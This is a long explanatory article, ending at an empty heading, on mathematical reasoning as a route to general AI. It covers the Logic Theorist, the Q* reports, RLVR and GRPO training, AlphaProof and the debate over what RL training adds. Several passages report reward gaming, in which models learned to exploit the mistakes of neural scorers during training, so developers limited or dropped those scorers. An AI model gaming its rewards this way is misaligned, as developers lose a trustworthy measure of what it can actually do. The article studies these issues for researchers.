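# Mathematical reasoning as a step toward general AI: the case for and against

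## How mathematics came to be treated as a test of general AI

Mathematical reasoning means working out answers and proofs in steps that each follow from earlier ones. AI researchers have used it to test their machines since the 1950s. It has recently become one of the main tests of language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text by predicting what comes next.

Many researchers see progress in mathematics as both a sign of general capability and a route to it. General capability is the ability to do most kinds of intellectual work well, including kinds a system was not specifically trained for. It comes in degrees, whereas "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) refers to a threshold that people define differently. Other researchers think that mathematics suits machines unusually well because answers are easy to check, and that success in it is weak evidence of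 how well a system would do at work such as running a laboratory or negotiating a contract.

### Answers, proofs and formal proofs

"Doing mathematics" covers three different activities for a language model, and the simplest is calculating an answer. *The real research behind the wild rumors* (2023), from the newsletter Understanding AI, gives the example of a puzzle in which apples pass between John, Susan, Bob and Charlie. Solving it requires working out ((5+6−3−3−1)/2+3+7)/3+4, which comes to 8. "5+6=11" appears thousands of times in a model's training text, but the long expression probably never does. The model therefore often fails when it has to answer at once, and does better when it first writes out the intermediate results, known as the chain of thought. A program can check the answer by comparing it with 8, but this tests only the final number, so a model that reaches 8 through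 two errors that cancel out will also pass.

An informal proof is an argument, written in ordinary language, that a statement holds in every case. One example is the proof that the sum of two odd numbers is always even. Every odd number is one more than twice some whole number, so the two can be written as 2m+1 and 2n+1. Their sum is 2(m+n+1), which is twice a whole number and therefore even. No list of examples could establish this, because there are infinitely many odd numbers. Most published mathematics takes this form, and its weakness is that people have to check it by reading it. Authors skip steps they consider obvious, errors can go unnoticed in those steps, and for a long argument in a specialised field only a handful of people may be able to find them.

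A formal proof states every step in a language exact enough for a computer to check. At a 2023 workshop, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi traced the ambition to write such proofs back to Leibniz, who dreamed in the seventeenth century of a universal language that would let machines reason by calculation. Vardi's history, which appears in the National Academies' *Overview and Grand Vision* (2023), ends with a 1979 definition by Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow, under which a proof system is an algorithm and a proof is rigorous because it can be checked.

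Lean is the most widely used language for writing formal proofs, and also the program that checks them. One very short Lean proof has two lines. The first line states the theorem that a + b = b + a for any natural numbers a and b. The second line proves it by applying a fact from Lean's library, that the order of addition makes no difference, to a and b. Lean puts a and b into the library fact, finds that the result matches the first line, and accepts the proof. If someone changes the plus signs in the first line to minus signs, the second line no longer fits and Lean reports an error. Long proofs consist of many such steps.

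Lean does not check whether the statement at the top of a file is the problem its author meant to solve. A person still has to confirm that, as the Hindustan Times explained in *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026). For example, to prove that there are infinitely many primes, the author must state that for *every* number there is a larger prime. If the author writes "for *some* number" by mistake, Lean will accept a trivial proof (2 is a prime larger than 1), which establishes only that at least one prime exists.

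A verifier is any procedure that decides whether an answer is right. Examples include comparison with a known answer, Lean, and the tests a programmer runs on new code. Much of the disagreement over mathematics and general AI arises because few other kinds of work have verifiers as easy to run and as reliable as those in mathematics.

### From the Logic Theorist to school word problems

The mathematician Geordie Williamson told the same National Academies workshop that mathematics had been a litmus test for AI from the beginning, citing a 1948 paper by Alan Turing. The first serious attempt at the test was the Logic Theorist, a program that Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon devised in 1955 and 1956. According to Moews and Shrager (2026), in *Executable Archaeology*, the group started with chess, then considered geometry, and moved to symbolic logic because they would not have to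 simulate diagrams and eyesight. Part of the early appeal of this kind of mathematics was therefore that it avoided tasks that were hard for machines.

The program tried to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. Given a formula, it looked for an axiom or earlier theorem that it could turn into the formula by replacing letters with other expressions. For example, replacing q with p in the axiom "if q, then p or q" gives the theorem "if p, then p or p". When that failed, the program looked for a known statement "if A, then B" in which B matched the formula, and tried to prove A instead. It could also combine "if A, then B" and "if B, then C" to get "if A, then C".

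Simon told a class in January 1956 that he and Newell had "invented a thinking machine" over Christmas. No computer had run the program yet. Simon's wife, his children and some graduate students acted it out by hand. It still did not fully run on a computer when Newell and Simon took it that summer to the Dartmouth workshop, usually regarded as the birth of the field. It produced its first proof on a computer in August 1956. The computer version went on to prove 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia*, and for a later theorem it found a shorter proof than the published one. Moews and Shrager have since repaired the hand-simulated version of 1956 and run it on a computer, probably for the first time, and it proved 40 of the 52.

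Newell, Shaw and Simon presented the Logic Theorist as a model of human problem solving and built a more ambitious successor, the General Problem Solver, on the same ideas. But the Logic Theorist could only prove theorems in elementary logic. A machine can therefore do something that takes a clever person effort without having that person's other abilities.

When language models arrived, they could write about almost anything but were poor at arithmetic. In a 2024 interview with the University of Washington, Niloofar Mireshghallah said one reason was that a model that predicts the next word has trouble working out rules and principles, whereas mathematics requires going back and forth and deducing. To measure this weakness, researchers released two sets of problems in 2021 that became standard. GSM8K, from OpenAI, consists of about 8,500 primary-school word problems. MATH is harder and draws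 on mathematics competitions. The original GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored around 53 percent on MATH, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's secret "Strawberry" project teaches AI models autonomous Internet research skills* (2024).

### The Q* reports

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. A Reuters article, *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), seemed to partly explain the dismissal. Two unnamed sources said that, before the dismissal, several staff researchers had written to the board about a discovery that they thought could threaten humanity. The sources described the letter as one item in a longer list of grievances. One of them connected it with a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), which some at OpenAI believed could be a breakthrough in the search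 for AGI. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that surpass humans in most economically valuable tasks. By this account, Q* could solve certain mathematical problems at the level of grade-school pupils, given vast computing resources.

Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify the claims about Q*, and the staff who reportedly wrote the letter did not respond to requests for comment. A person familiar with the matter soon told The Verge, as quoted by 9to5Mac, that the board "never received a letter about such a breakthrough" and that research progress played no part in the dismissal. A week later, The Messenger's *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023) reported that two people familiar with the board's thinking also denied that it had received a letter and said it was unclear whether anyone had written one.

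There is better evidence for the Q* project than for the letter. The Decoder noted that when The Verge asked Altman about Q*, he called the report an "unfortunate leak" and would not discuss it, which is hard to reconcile with the project being made up. Anonymous sources both support and dispute the account of the letter, and the story that a mathematical breakthrough led to Altman's removal should carry very little weight.

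A neural network's ability to do grade-school arithmetic reportedly caused alarm, although pocket calculators have done such arithmetic for decades. A calculator follows fixed instructions that lead to a single answer, while a neural network learns patterns from data. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, inferred, as many people did at the time, that a network's ability to reach correct solutions on its own suggests a capacity for higher reasoning. Reuters made a similar argument. Generative AI could write and translate by predicting likely words, and its answers to the same question could vary widely, so mastery of a subject with only one right answer would imply something closer to human reasoning.

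That explanation is incomplete. GPT-4 was already solving about half of a much harder set of problems, so the level of the arithmetic cannot have been what made the results newsworthy. Two details in the reports fit better. The Information, a technology publication, wrote that the new model could solve problems it had not seen before, which would mean it was not relying on memory. The mention of vast computing resources also hints at a method that improves with more computing power. Reuters' source said that the results had made researchers very optimistic about Q*'s *future* success. If so, they were extrapolating from the method, and the test scores mattered to them mainly as early evidence that it worked.

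Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech saw no evidence that any technology OpenAI was developing was on a path to AGI. He also thought the company was unlikely to have ideas that the many others working on the problem had missed (quoted in IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Board Didn't Receive A Letter*, 2023).

The following July, Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024) reported that Q* had been renamed Strawberry. In September OpenAI released a model called o1, which Metz's *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning* (2024) identified as the model known inside the company as Strawberry. If both reports are right, OpenAI released Q*, the supposed threat to humanity, as a commercial product in under ten months.

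Still, o1 was a real advance, as one of the first reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 averaged 74 percent on the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, compared with 12 percent for its predecessor, GPT-4o. By then, the leading models did so well on GSM8K and MATH that OpenAI no longer considered either set useful for telling them apart.

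o1 wrote its mathematics in ordinary language. Google DeepMind had taken the formal route that summer and reached silver-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, with three of its four solutions coming from AlphaProof, a system that writes proofs in Lean, as ZME Science described in *DeepMind AI Matches Top Students in Solving Math Olympiad Problems* (2024). The two routes had more in common than this suggests. On the day of o1's release Jason Rute, in the forum thread by van Doorn, Topaz and Rute (2024), *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"*, remarked that OpenAI's approach strongly resembled what already worked for formal theorem proving.

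### Three claims

The 2023 Reuters article moved in two sentences from the idea that a machine able to do mathematics would reason more like a human to the idea that it could help with new scientific research. Either could be true without the other. Similar ideas were run together on a larger scale in November 2026, after Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to produce a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians are still studying the proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a veteran advocate of AI safety, said that people had named this result in advance as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026), which quoted him, also raised the possibility that the skill does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding but might still speed up AI research.

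The *indicator claim* is that success in mathematics shows that a model has general reasoning ability. Evidence would support it if, across many models, those that did better at mathematics also did better at unrelated work such as legal analysis or planning, and if mathematics predicted performance on that work better than other tests did. The second condition matters because larger models tend to improve at nearly everything, so a correlation would appear even if mathematics had no special standing. The problems also have to be new to the model, because contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in the training data, means that the test measures memory instead of reasoning. Models that excel at mathematics but remain weak elsewhere would count against the claim. The Logic Theorist was an extreme case. OpenAI's own trials of o1-preview, an early version of o1, gave a mild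 hint of the same pattern. Human judges strongly preferred it to GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but did not prefer it for some natural-language tasks.

The *training claim* is that training a model on mathematics makes it better at other things. Improvement in one kind of task from training on another is known as transfer. To test for it, researchers train two copies of a model, one on mathematics and the other for just as long on something else, and then give both the same tests outside mathematics. A company's report on a finished product cannot replace such an experiment. OpenAI found that o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 subject categories of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but it did not separate the effect of mathematics from that of the rest of o1's training.

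If the training claim is false, the indicator claim can suffer too. When a laboratory trains a model intensively on mathematics and nothing transfers, the model's mathematics score rises while its other abilities stay the same, so the score becomes a worse guide to its general ability than it was before the training. People easily confuse the training claim with the weaker idea that *methods* from mathematics will work elsewhere. Understanding AI argued in 2023 that step-by-step techniques designed for mathematical problems could have much broader uses. That could be true even if practice in mathematics improved only mathematics, provided that developers could apply the same techniques to law or biology with training material from those fields.

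The *tool claim* is that a model good at mathematics can speed up science and AI research because these use mathematics. The model doesn't need general ability for this, just as a calculator is useful without it. Evidence for the claim would be projects that finish sooner, or produce results other scientists use, after the model does mathematics that had been holding them up. A comparison between similar teams with and without the model would be stronger evidence. The claim fails where something other than mathematics causes the delay. For example, if a drug trial lasts three years because the disease takes three years to run its course, a faster proof saves no time. The model would also help less in open-ended research, where choosing the question and judging the result are part of the task and there is no quick way to verify the answer.

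AI research is the application with the highest stakes, since better mathematics might produce better models, which would then do better mathematics. This would be a form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems at an increasing pace. Understanding AI said that proving the Riemann hypothesis looked similar to the mathematical optimisation that makes models more capable, but acknowledged that nobody knows whether faster progress will follow. If mathematics is what limits AI research, a model with no talent outside mathematics could start such a process.

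## How language models are trained to reason mathematically

A reasoning model such as o1 starts out as an ordinary language model. Developers train a network to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text that includes textbooks, forum answers and worked exercises. The result, called a base model, has learned a lot of mathematics, but when someone gives it a problem, it only continues the text in a plausible way, which often produces a wrong answer.

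One way to improve a model's mathematical reasoning is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people supply worked solutions and the model learns to imitate them. Good solutions are expensive to write. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) adds that imitating human methods may keep a model from finding better ones. Guo and Yang's company, DeepSeek, instead used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which needs only problems and a verifier to check the answers. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes it more likely to write the kind of text that led to right answers.

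### One pass through the loop

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a clean example of RLVR because DeepSeek applied it directly to a base model, without SFT. At each training step, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 problems. The solutions differed because the model chooses its tokens partly at random. Each solution had to contain a chain of thought followed by a final answer in a fixed place, where a program could find it.

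The program then compared each final answer with the known one or, for a programming problem, ran the code on a set of test cases. A solution received one reward for being correct and another for following the required format. The training software then adjusted the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the better solutions more probable and the worse ones less probable. The updated model went on to the next 32 problems. DeepSeek repeated this process 10,400 times.

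The model's average score on the 2024 AIME, a high-school exam, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, compared with 74 percent for o1. Its solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. It began to check its own work and try alternatives without being shown examples of this, and at one point in training its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. A likely explanation is that solutions containing a check were right more often, so training reinforced them even though the verifier checked only the final answer.

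### How GRPO assigns credit

A reward of 1 or 0 means little until one knows how hard the problem was. An older algorithm, PPO, deals with this by training a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek later used for R1-Zero. GRPO drops the second network and compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same problem. The score that attempt *i* receives is its advantage:

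A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Here r_i is the reward for attempt *i*, and the mean and standard deviation are those of all the rewards in the group.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right, so that the rewards are two 1s and six 0s. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The two positive scores balance the six negative ones exactly. The same calculation for other numbers of right attempts gives:

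| Right attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each right attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

A rare success or failure therefore has a large effect on training. But the model learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves, because every reward then equals the mean and every advantage has a numerator of zero. The standard deviation is also zero, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) mentions that implementations add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero. For RLVR to work, the base model must already succeed occasionally, and developers need harder problems as the easy ones stop being useful.

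GRPO applies the same advantage to every token of an attempt, so a sensible step in a failed solution becomes less probable along with the mistake that ruined it. Such errors tend to average out only over many attempts. To keep the updates from going too far, the objective includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. It also "clips" each update, so that once a token's probability has risen or fallen by more than a set proportion, pushing it further in that direction brings no additional gain.

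### Rewarding steps, and searching with Lean

RLVR would fully reward a solution to the apple puzzle in which two errors cancelled out. One remedy is to reward each step of the chain of thought. Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI explored this approach in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), and *DeepSeekMath* describes how to combine it with GRPO. A second model scores every step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and all later ones. An error in the third step therefore lowers the advantages of tokens in the first three steps, but not of those in later steps.

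The scorer is itself a neural network, and it can be wrong. Guo and colleagues did not use neural scorers for reasoning problems, either for steps or for whole answers, because they had found that models learn to exploit the scorers' mistakes during large-scale training. Retraining the scorer also takes a lot of computing power. Checking the model's answer against the known answer is crude, but much harder for the model to exploit.

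Lean can check every step without that weakness. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains how AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that contributed to the silver-medal result of 2024, learns by trial and error inside Lean. At any point in a proof, Lean displays what is known and what remains to be shown. AlphaProof's network proposes several next moves, called tactics, and estimates how much of the proof is left. Lean carries out each valid tactic and displays the new state of the proof. AlphaProof searches the resulting tree of states much as a chess program searches moves, spending most effort on the branches that look closest to completion.

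Some tactics split a goal into two branches, both of which must be proved. For example, to prove "Q and P" from "P and Q", the system has to prove Q and P separately. The system loses one point for each tactic it uses, which encourages short proofs. After a split, only the longest branch counts toward this penalty, which encourages the system to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

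AlphaProof first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then on some 300,000 individual steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. It needed far more problems than people had written in Lean, so the team used autoformalisation, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical writing into a formal language. A language model turned about one million problems into roughly 80 million formal ones. Many translations were presumably unfaithful, but this did little harm to training because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement. AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove it and learn from whether Lean accepted the proof.

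### More computation at answer time

Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more computing power on each problem after training has ended. The simplest way is to have the model produce a longer chain of thought. Another is to sample many solutions and take the most common final answer, since wrong solutions tend to reach different answers. Guo and colleagues raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9 to 86.7 percent with this second method.

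AlphaProof has two further options. It can search a larger tree, or it can go on learning while it works on a single problem. In the second case the system generates variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and runs the whole training loop on those before it returns to the original. Hubert and colleagues measured what this buys, in time on Google's TPU chips, using past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam competition for undergraduates:

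| Average computation per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, learning on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, learning on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The setting in the last row uses 360,000 times as much computation as the one in the first row and solves at most about twice as many problems. At the 2024 Olympiad, experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof spent two to three days on each of the three it solved. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, Google's Gemini model suggested hundreds of possible answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones.

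Running many copies of a model in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. If each copy has a 2 percent chance of solving a problem and the attempts are independent, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one of 100 copies succeeds. In practice, copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure is lower. Developers can also have the copies work as agents that communicate, with some proposing intermediate results while others look for errors. Either way, developers need a way to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Lean can check formal proofs automatically with little computation, but each informal proof needs a careful reading.

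### Does training create ability or draw it out?

Guo and colleagues say that R1-Zero's reasoning emerged during training. They also conclude that base models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that the right problems, a reliable verifier and enough computation unlock it. These descriptions imply different limits on progress. If RLVR creates ability, developers might keep improving a model for as long as they can fund more training, but if it only draws out what the base model could already do, progress will stop once training has drawn all of that out.

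Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of a model's k attempts is right. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliable the model is, while pass@256 comes closer to measuring which problems it can solve at all.

A made-up test with two problems shows how the measures can diverge. The base model solves the easier problem in 30 percent of attempts and the harder one in 1 percent. After training, it solves the easier one in 90 percent of attempts but never solves the harder one. Average pass@1 rises from 15.5 to 45 percent. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model is almost certain to solve the easier one and has a 92 percent chance of solving the harder one, while the trained model can solve only the easier one.

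Yue and colleagues found this pattern across all their mathematics tests, in both Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama models. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained counterpart by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent during training, while pass@256 steadily fell.

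A model given 256 attempts might guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought behind right answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound chain for 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K and for five of six clear cases in the AIME. These samples are small, but the same pattern appeared in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is nearly impossible. They also found that the base model would have been quite likely to write the trained model's solutions, although they checked this on only two AIME problems. A model that had instead learned from solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. So in these experiments, small models acquired new ways of reasoning only when they learned from a stronger model.

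#### Gains from random rewards

Two months later, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Spurious Rewards* that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, by 21.4 percentage points. Training with correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. In the first version of the paper, they also reported gains of 24.1 points from rewarding wrong answers and 13.8 points from rewarding the format alone.

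Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, and their effects on the model should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues traced the gain to GRPO's clipping, which affects common and rare tokens differently. If clipping limits each change to 20 percent, a token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the upper limit, because probabilities stop at 1, so clipping restrains it only on the way down, at 0.72. A token with a probability of 0.02 can reach the limit in both directions, at 0.024 and 0.016. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model already does most of the time. This model often reasoned by writing program code without running it, and the share of solutions that did so rose from 65 to over 90 percent. If such solutions are correct more often, the score rises even though the model has learned no mathematics.

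Other researchers attribute the gain to contamination. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with random and deliberately inverted rewards, and its subtitle attributes "unreliable results" to contamination. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this literature, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, when shown the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest in 54.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model of similar size. On an uncontaminated test, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers of the network that, on its account, switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

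Neither explanation is settled. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's output is, and *Checking the Checkers* credits this line of work with also finding gains outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) further weakens the case that memorised problems explain the gains. In one experiment, the researchers gave a version of another model, OLMo-2, an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, followed by random tokens instead of a problem, and rewarded its output by coin toss. Its accuracy on real problems it had not trained on rose from 20.5 percent to as much as 68.5 percent. The result was very different without the instruction, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen and Llama models.

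Some of that gain may come from learning to put the answer where the grader looks for it, which adds 13.8 points according to Shao and colleagues' figures. But a model cannot learn mathematics from nonsense and random rewards, so it must already have had the ability. A higher score after RLVR therefore does not by itself show that the model learned to reason better. To show that, experimenters also need a comparison with random rewards, on problems newer than the model.

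#### Longer training and harder problems

The main reply to Yue and colleagues is that their models had not trained for long enough. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model for much longer than usual, and their abstract claims that this uncovered strategies that base models could not reach "even under extensive sampling". But in *Scaling Up RL* (2025), simply extending a run caused a sudden drop on a programming test, and the researchers had to reset the reference copy of the model and part of the training software's state before the model improved again. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that after thousands of steps ProRL's gains shrank and the model stagnated or even got worse, and it proposes sampling more solutions per problem.

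Several papers from 2026 help explain both sides' findings. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but more went from solvable to unsolved, so the total fell and hid the gains. When the researchers trained only on the hardest group of problems, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. This is good evidence that RLVR can enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. However, the base model may already have been able to find some of the "new" solutions on rare occasions, since a problem it solves once in a thousand attempts has a 77 percent chance of going unsolved in 256.

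*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests that the contrast between creating new abilities and drawing out existing ones is partly misleading. It argues that RLVR improves a model's performance on small sub-tasks it can already do, which makes long chains of them possible for the first time. If a model gets each step of a ten-step proof right 30 percent of the time, it will complete the proof about once in 170,000 attempts, which is practically never. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90 percent, the model will complete the proof about one time in three, even though none of the steps is new to it. The model would need to learn this from shorter problems that use the same steps, because nearly every group of attempts at the ten-step problem would contain only failures.

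Evidence from inside the networks suggests that reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities the model already has. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the weights change along nearly straight lines, which is expected if training mostly amplifies tendencies that were present early on. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changes which outputs the model favours but leaves its internal representation of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. However, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 in three model families after adding guidance from a teacher on problems at the edge of the model's ability. This fits what Yue and colleagues had found about learning from a stronger model.

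AlphaProof is probably the best example of reinforcement learning taking a system well beyond its starting point. After a main training phase of about 80,000 TPU-days, the final version solved roughly 30 percent of past IMO problems with only 300 steps of search. Hubert and colleagues report that earlier versions could not reach that level even with vastly more search. This resembles a comparison at large k, where models get many attempts at each problem, and here the trained system won. But AlphaProof differs in almost every respect from the models that Yue and colleagues studied, including its tree search, its 80 million training problems and a verifier that checks each step. Its result therefore shows that reinforcement learning can add ability, but is weak evidence about whether ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on a few thousand problems does.

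For small open models with ordinary training, most of the measured gain is in reliability. Reliability matters because an answer that turns up once in 256 attempts is useless to someone who cannot tell which attempt is right. Losing rare solutions matters most when a verifier is available, because then one correct attempt is enough. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends that developers treat preserving rare solutions, making common ones reliable and discovering new ones as separate goals, since the usual reward does not distinguish between them. It is unclear whether the same is true of the largest commercial models, whose developers publish little about their training. Whether the habits that RLVR strengthens, such as checking one's work, also help in other subjects is a separate question.

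### Why mathematics and programming suit the loop

R1-Zero's training generated 512 solutions per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million solutions that each had to be graded. At ten minutes per solution, grading them all would take one expert more than 400 working years. A program that compares two numbers can do it with negligible computation. The program also grades consistently, which matters because the model will learn to exploit any systematic mistake.

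Mathematics also has a large stock of problems with known answers, from competitions, textbooks and exams, and software can multiply it. For AlphaProof, software turned one million problems into 80 million and generated still more variants of a single hard problem. The problems range from primary-school sums to Olympiad questions, with many levels of difficulty in between. With GRPO, a model learns only from problems it sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so developers need problems at every level as the model improves.

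Programming has most of the same advantages, with test cases in place of known answers, but the speed of checking still matters. Solutions to short competition problems take moments to test. Larger software-engineering tasks take so long to evaluate that DeepSeek did not use RLVR on them extensively. Guo and colleagues report that R1 was not much better at these tasks than the company's previous model.

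Writing had no dependable verifier, so Guo and colleagues scored responses to writing and other general requests with a neural network trained on preferences between answers. They used this reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage, because with more steps the model began to exploit the scorer. Even within mathematics, the loop covers only part of the work. AlphaProof starts from a statement chosen by someone else and uses concepts already in Lean's library. Hubert and colleagues regard inventing new concepts and judging which questions are interesting as unsolved problems.

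## The case that mathematical reasoning leads to general capability

Several people who build mathematical AI expect it to lead to general capability. Christian Szegedy, then a researcher at Google, made an early case for this in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Sébastien Bubeck and Ernest Ryu, two OpenAI researchers who used to be academics working on the mathematics of optimisation, gave a newer version in OpenAI's podcast episode *What happens now that AI is good at math?* (April 2026). Nobody sets out the whole argument, but these statements, together with those of other researchers in the field, combine into five premises and a conclusion:

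1. A proof fails if one step fails, so a model that writes long proofs must either make very few errors or find and repair the ones it makes. This follows from what a proof is.
2. Other intellectual work also needs long, consistent reasoning, and a model that learns to correct itself in mathematics will correct itself elsewhere. This is an empirical claim, but its supporters defend it mainly by analogy with human education.
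3. The methods that train models in mathematics also work in other subjects. This is an empirical claim.
4. Scientists and engineers write their theories in mathematics, so a system that can reason about any mathematics can reason about those theories too. This is partly a philosophical claim about what reasoning is, and partly an empirical one about how much of science people can state precisely.
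5. Mathematical questions are clear and their answers undisputed, so researchers can measure progress, and models are solving problems that take people longer and longer. This is empirical about the past and an extrapolation about the future.

Conclusion: models that keep improving at mathematics will come to have general capability.

Self-correction, general training methods and the mathematical form of science each connect mathematics to other work in a separate way. Any one of them might be enough to make mathematics important, so the argument can hold even if one premise is false, but they don't all support the same conclusion.

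### Why one wrong step matters

Bubeck said on OpenAI's podcast that a hard mathematical problem takes days, weeks or sometimes years of thought, and that the thinking has to stay consistent throughout. He said that "if there is one single failure point, the entire argument is destroyed."

Simple arithmetic shows how demanding this is. If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, the probability that it gets 100 steps right is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. Now suppose that it catches and repairs nine errors in ten. Only one step in 1,000 stays wrong, and the probability rises to 0.999^100, about 90 percent. In general, if *e* is the chance of an error at each step, *c* the share of errors that the model repairs and *n* the number of steps, then

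P(correct) = (1 − e(1 − c))^n

With an error rate of 1 percent per step, this gives:

| Steps in the proof | No errors repaired | 90% repaired | 99% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

A model that repairs nine out of ten of its errors can write proofs ten times as long with the same reliability, but it would gain just as much by making a tenth as many errors in the first place. A long correct proof therefore does not show that a model can correct itself, although the text it writes while working on the proof may.

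The calculation assumes that all steps are equally hard, that any unrepaired error makes the proof fail, that repairs never spoil a correct step, and that errors are independent, so one error doesn't change the chance of another. The result depends heavily on the last assumption. Suppose a model makes no errors on nine problems in ten and gets one step in ten wrong on the rest. Its average accuracy is still 99 percent per step, but it completes 90 percent of 100-step proofs without any repairs.

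Checking may also miss almost all of a model's misunderstandings, even if it catches nearly all its sign errors. A model that has misunderstood a definition will probably make the same mistake when it checks its work.

Ryu's best-known result is only partial evidence that a model can correct itself. He used ChatGPT to settle a 42-year-old question about whether Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, a well-known optimisation algorithm, always converges. It took him 12 hours over three evenings, after he had tried for more than 40 hours without AI and failed. But Ryu did much of the correcting himself when the model made mistakes, and he steered it toward approaches that he thought were new.

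OpenAI's entry for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is better evidence, because the model worked alone. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), it had the same two 4.5-hour sessions as the human contestants, with no internet access or mathematical software. Three former medallists graded its proofs, some of them five to ten pages long, and accepted five out of six. The model gave no answer to the sixth problem, which suggests it could recognise that an attempt had failed, a large part of correcting it. Alex Wei, who led the work, considered the lack of an answer a good sign, since earlier models would often have produced a convincing but false proof.

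### The same arithmetic as an objection

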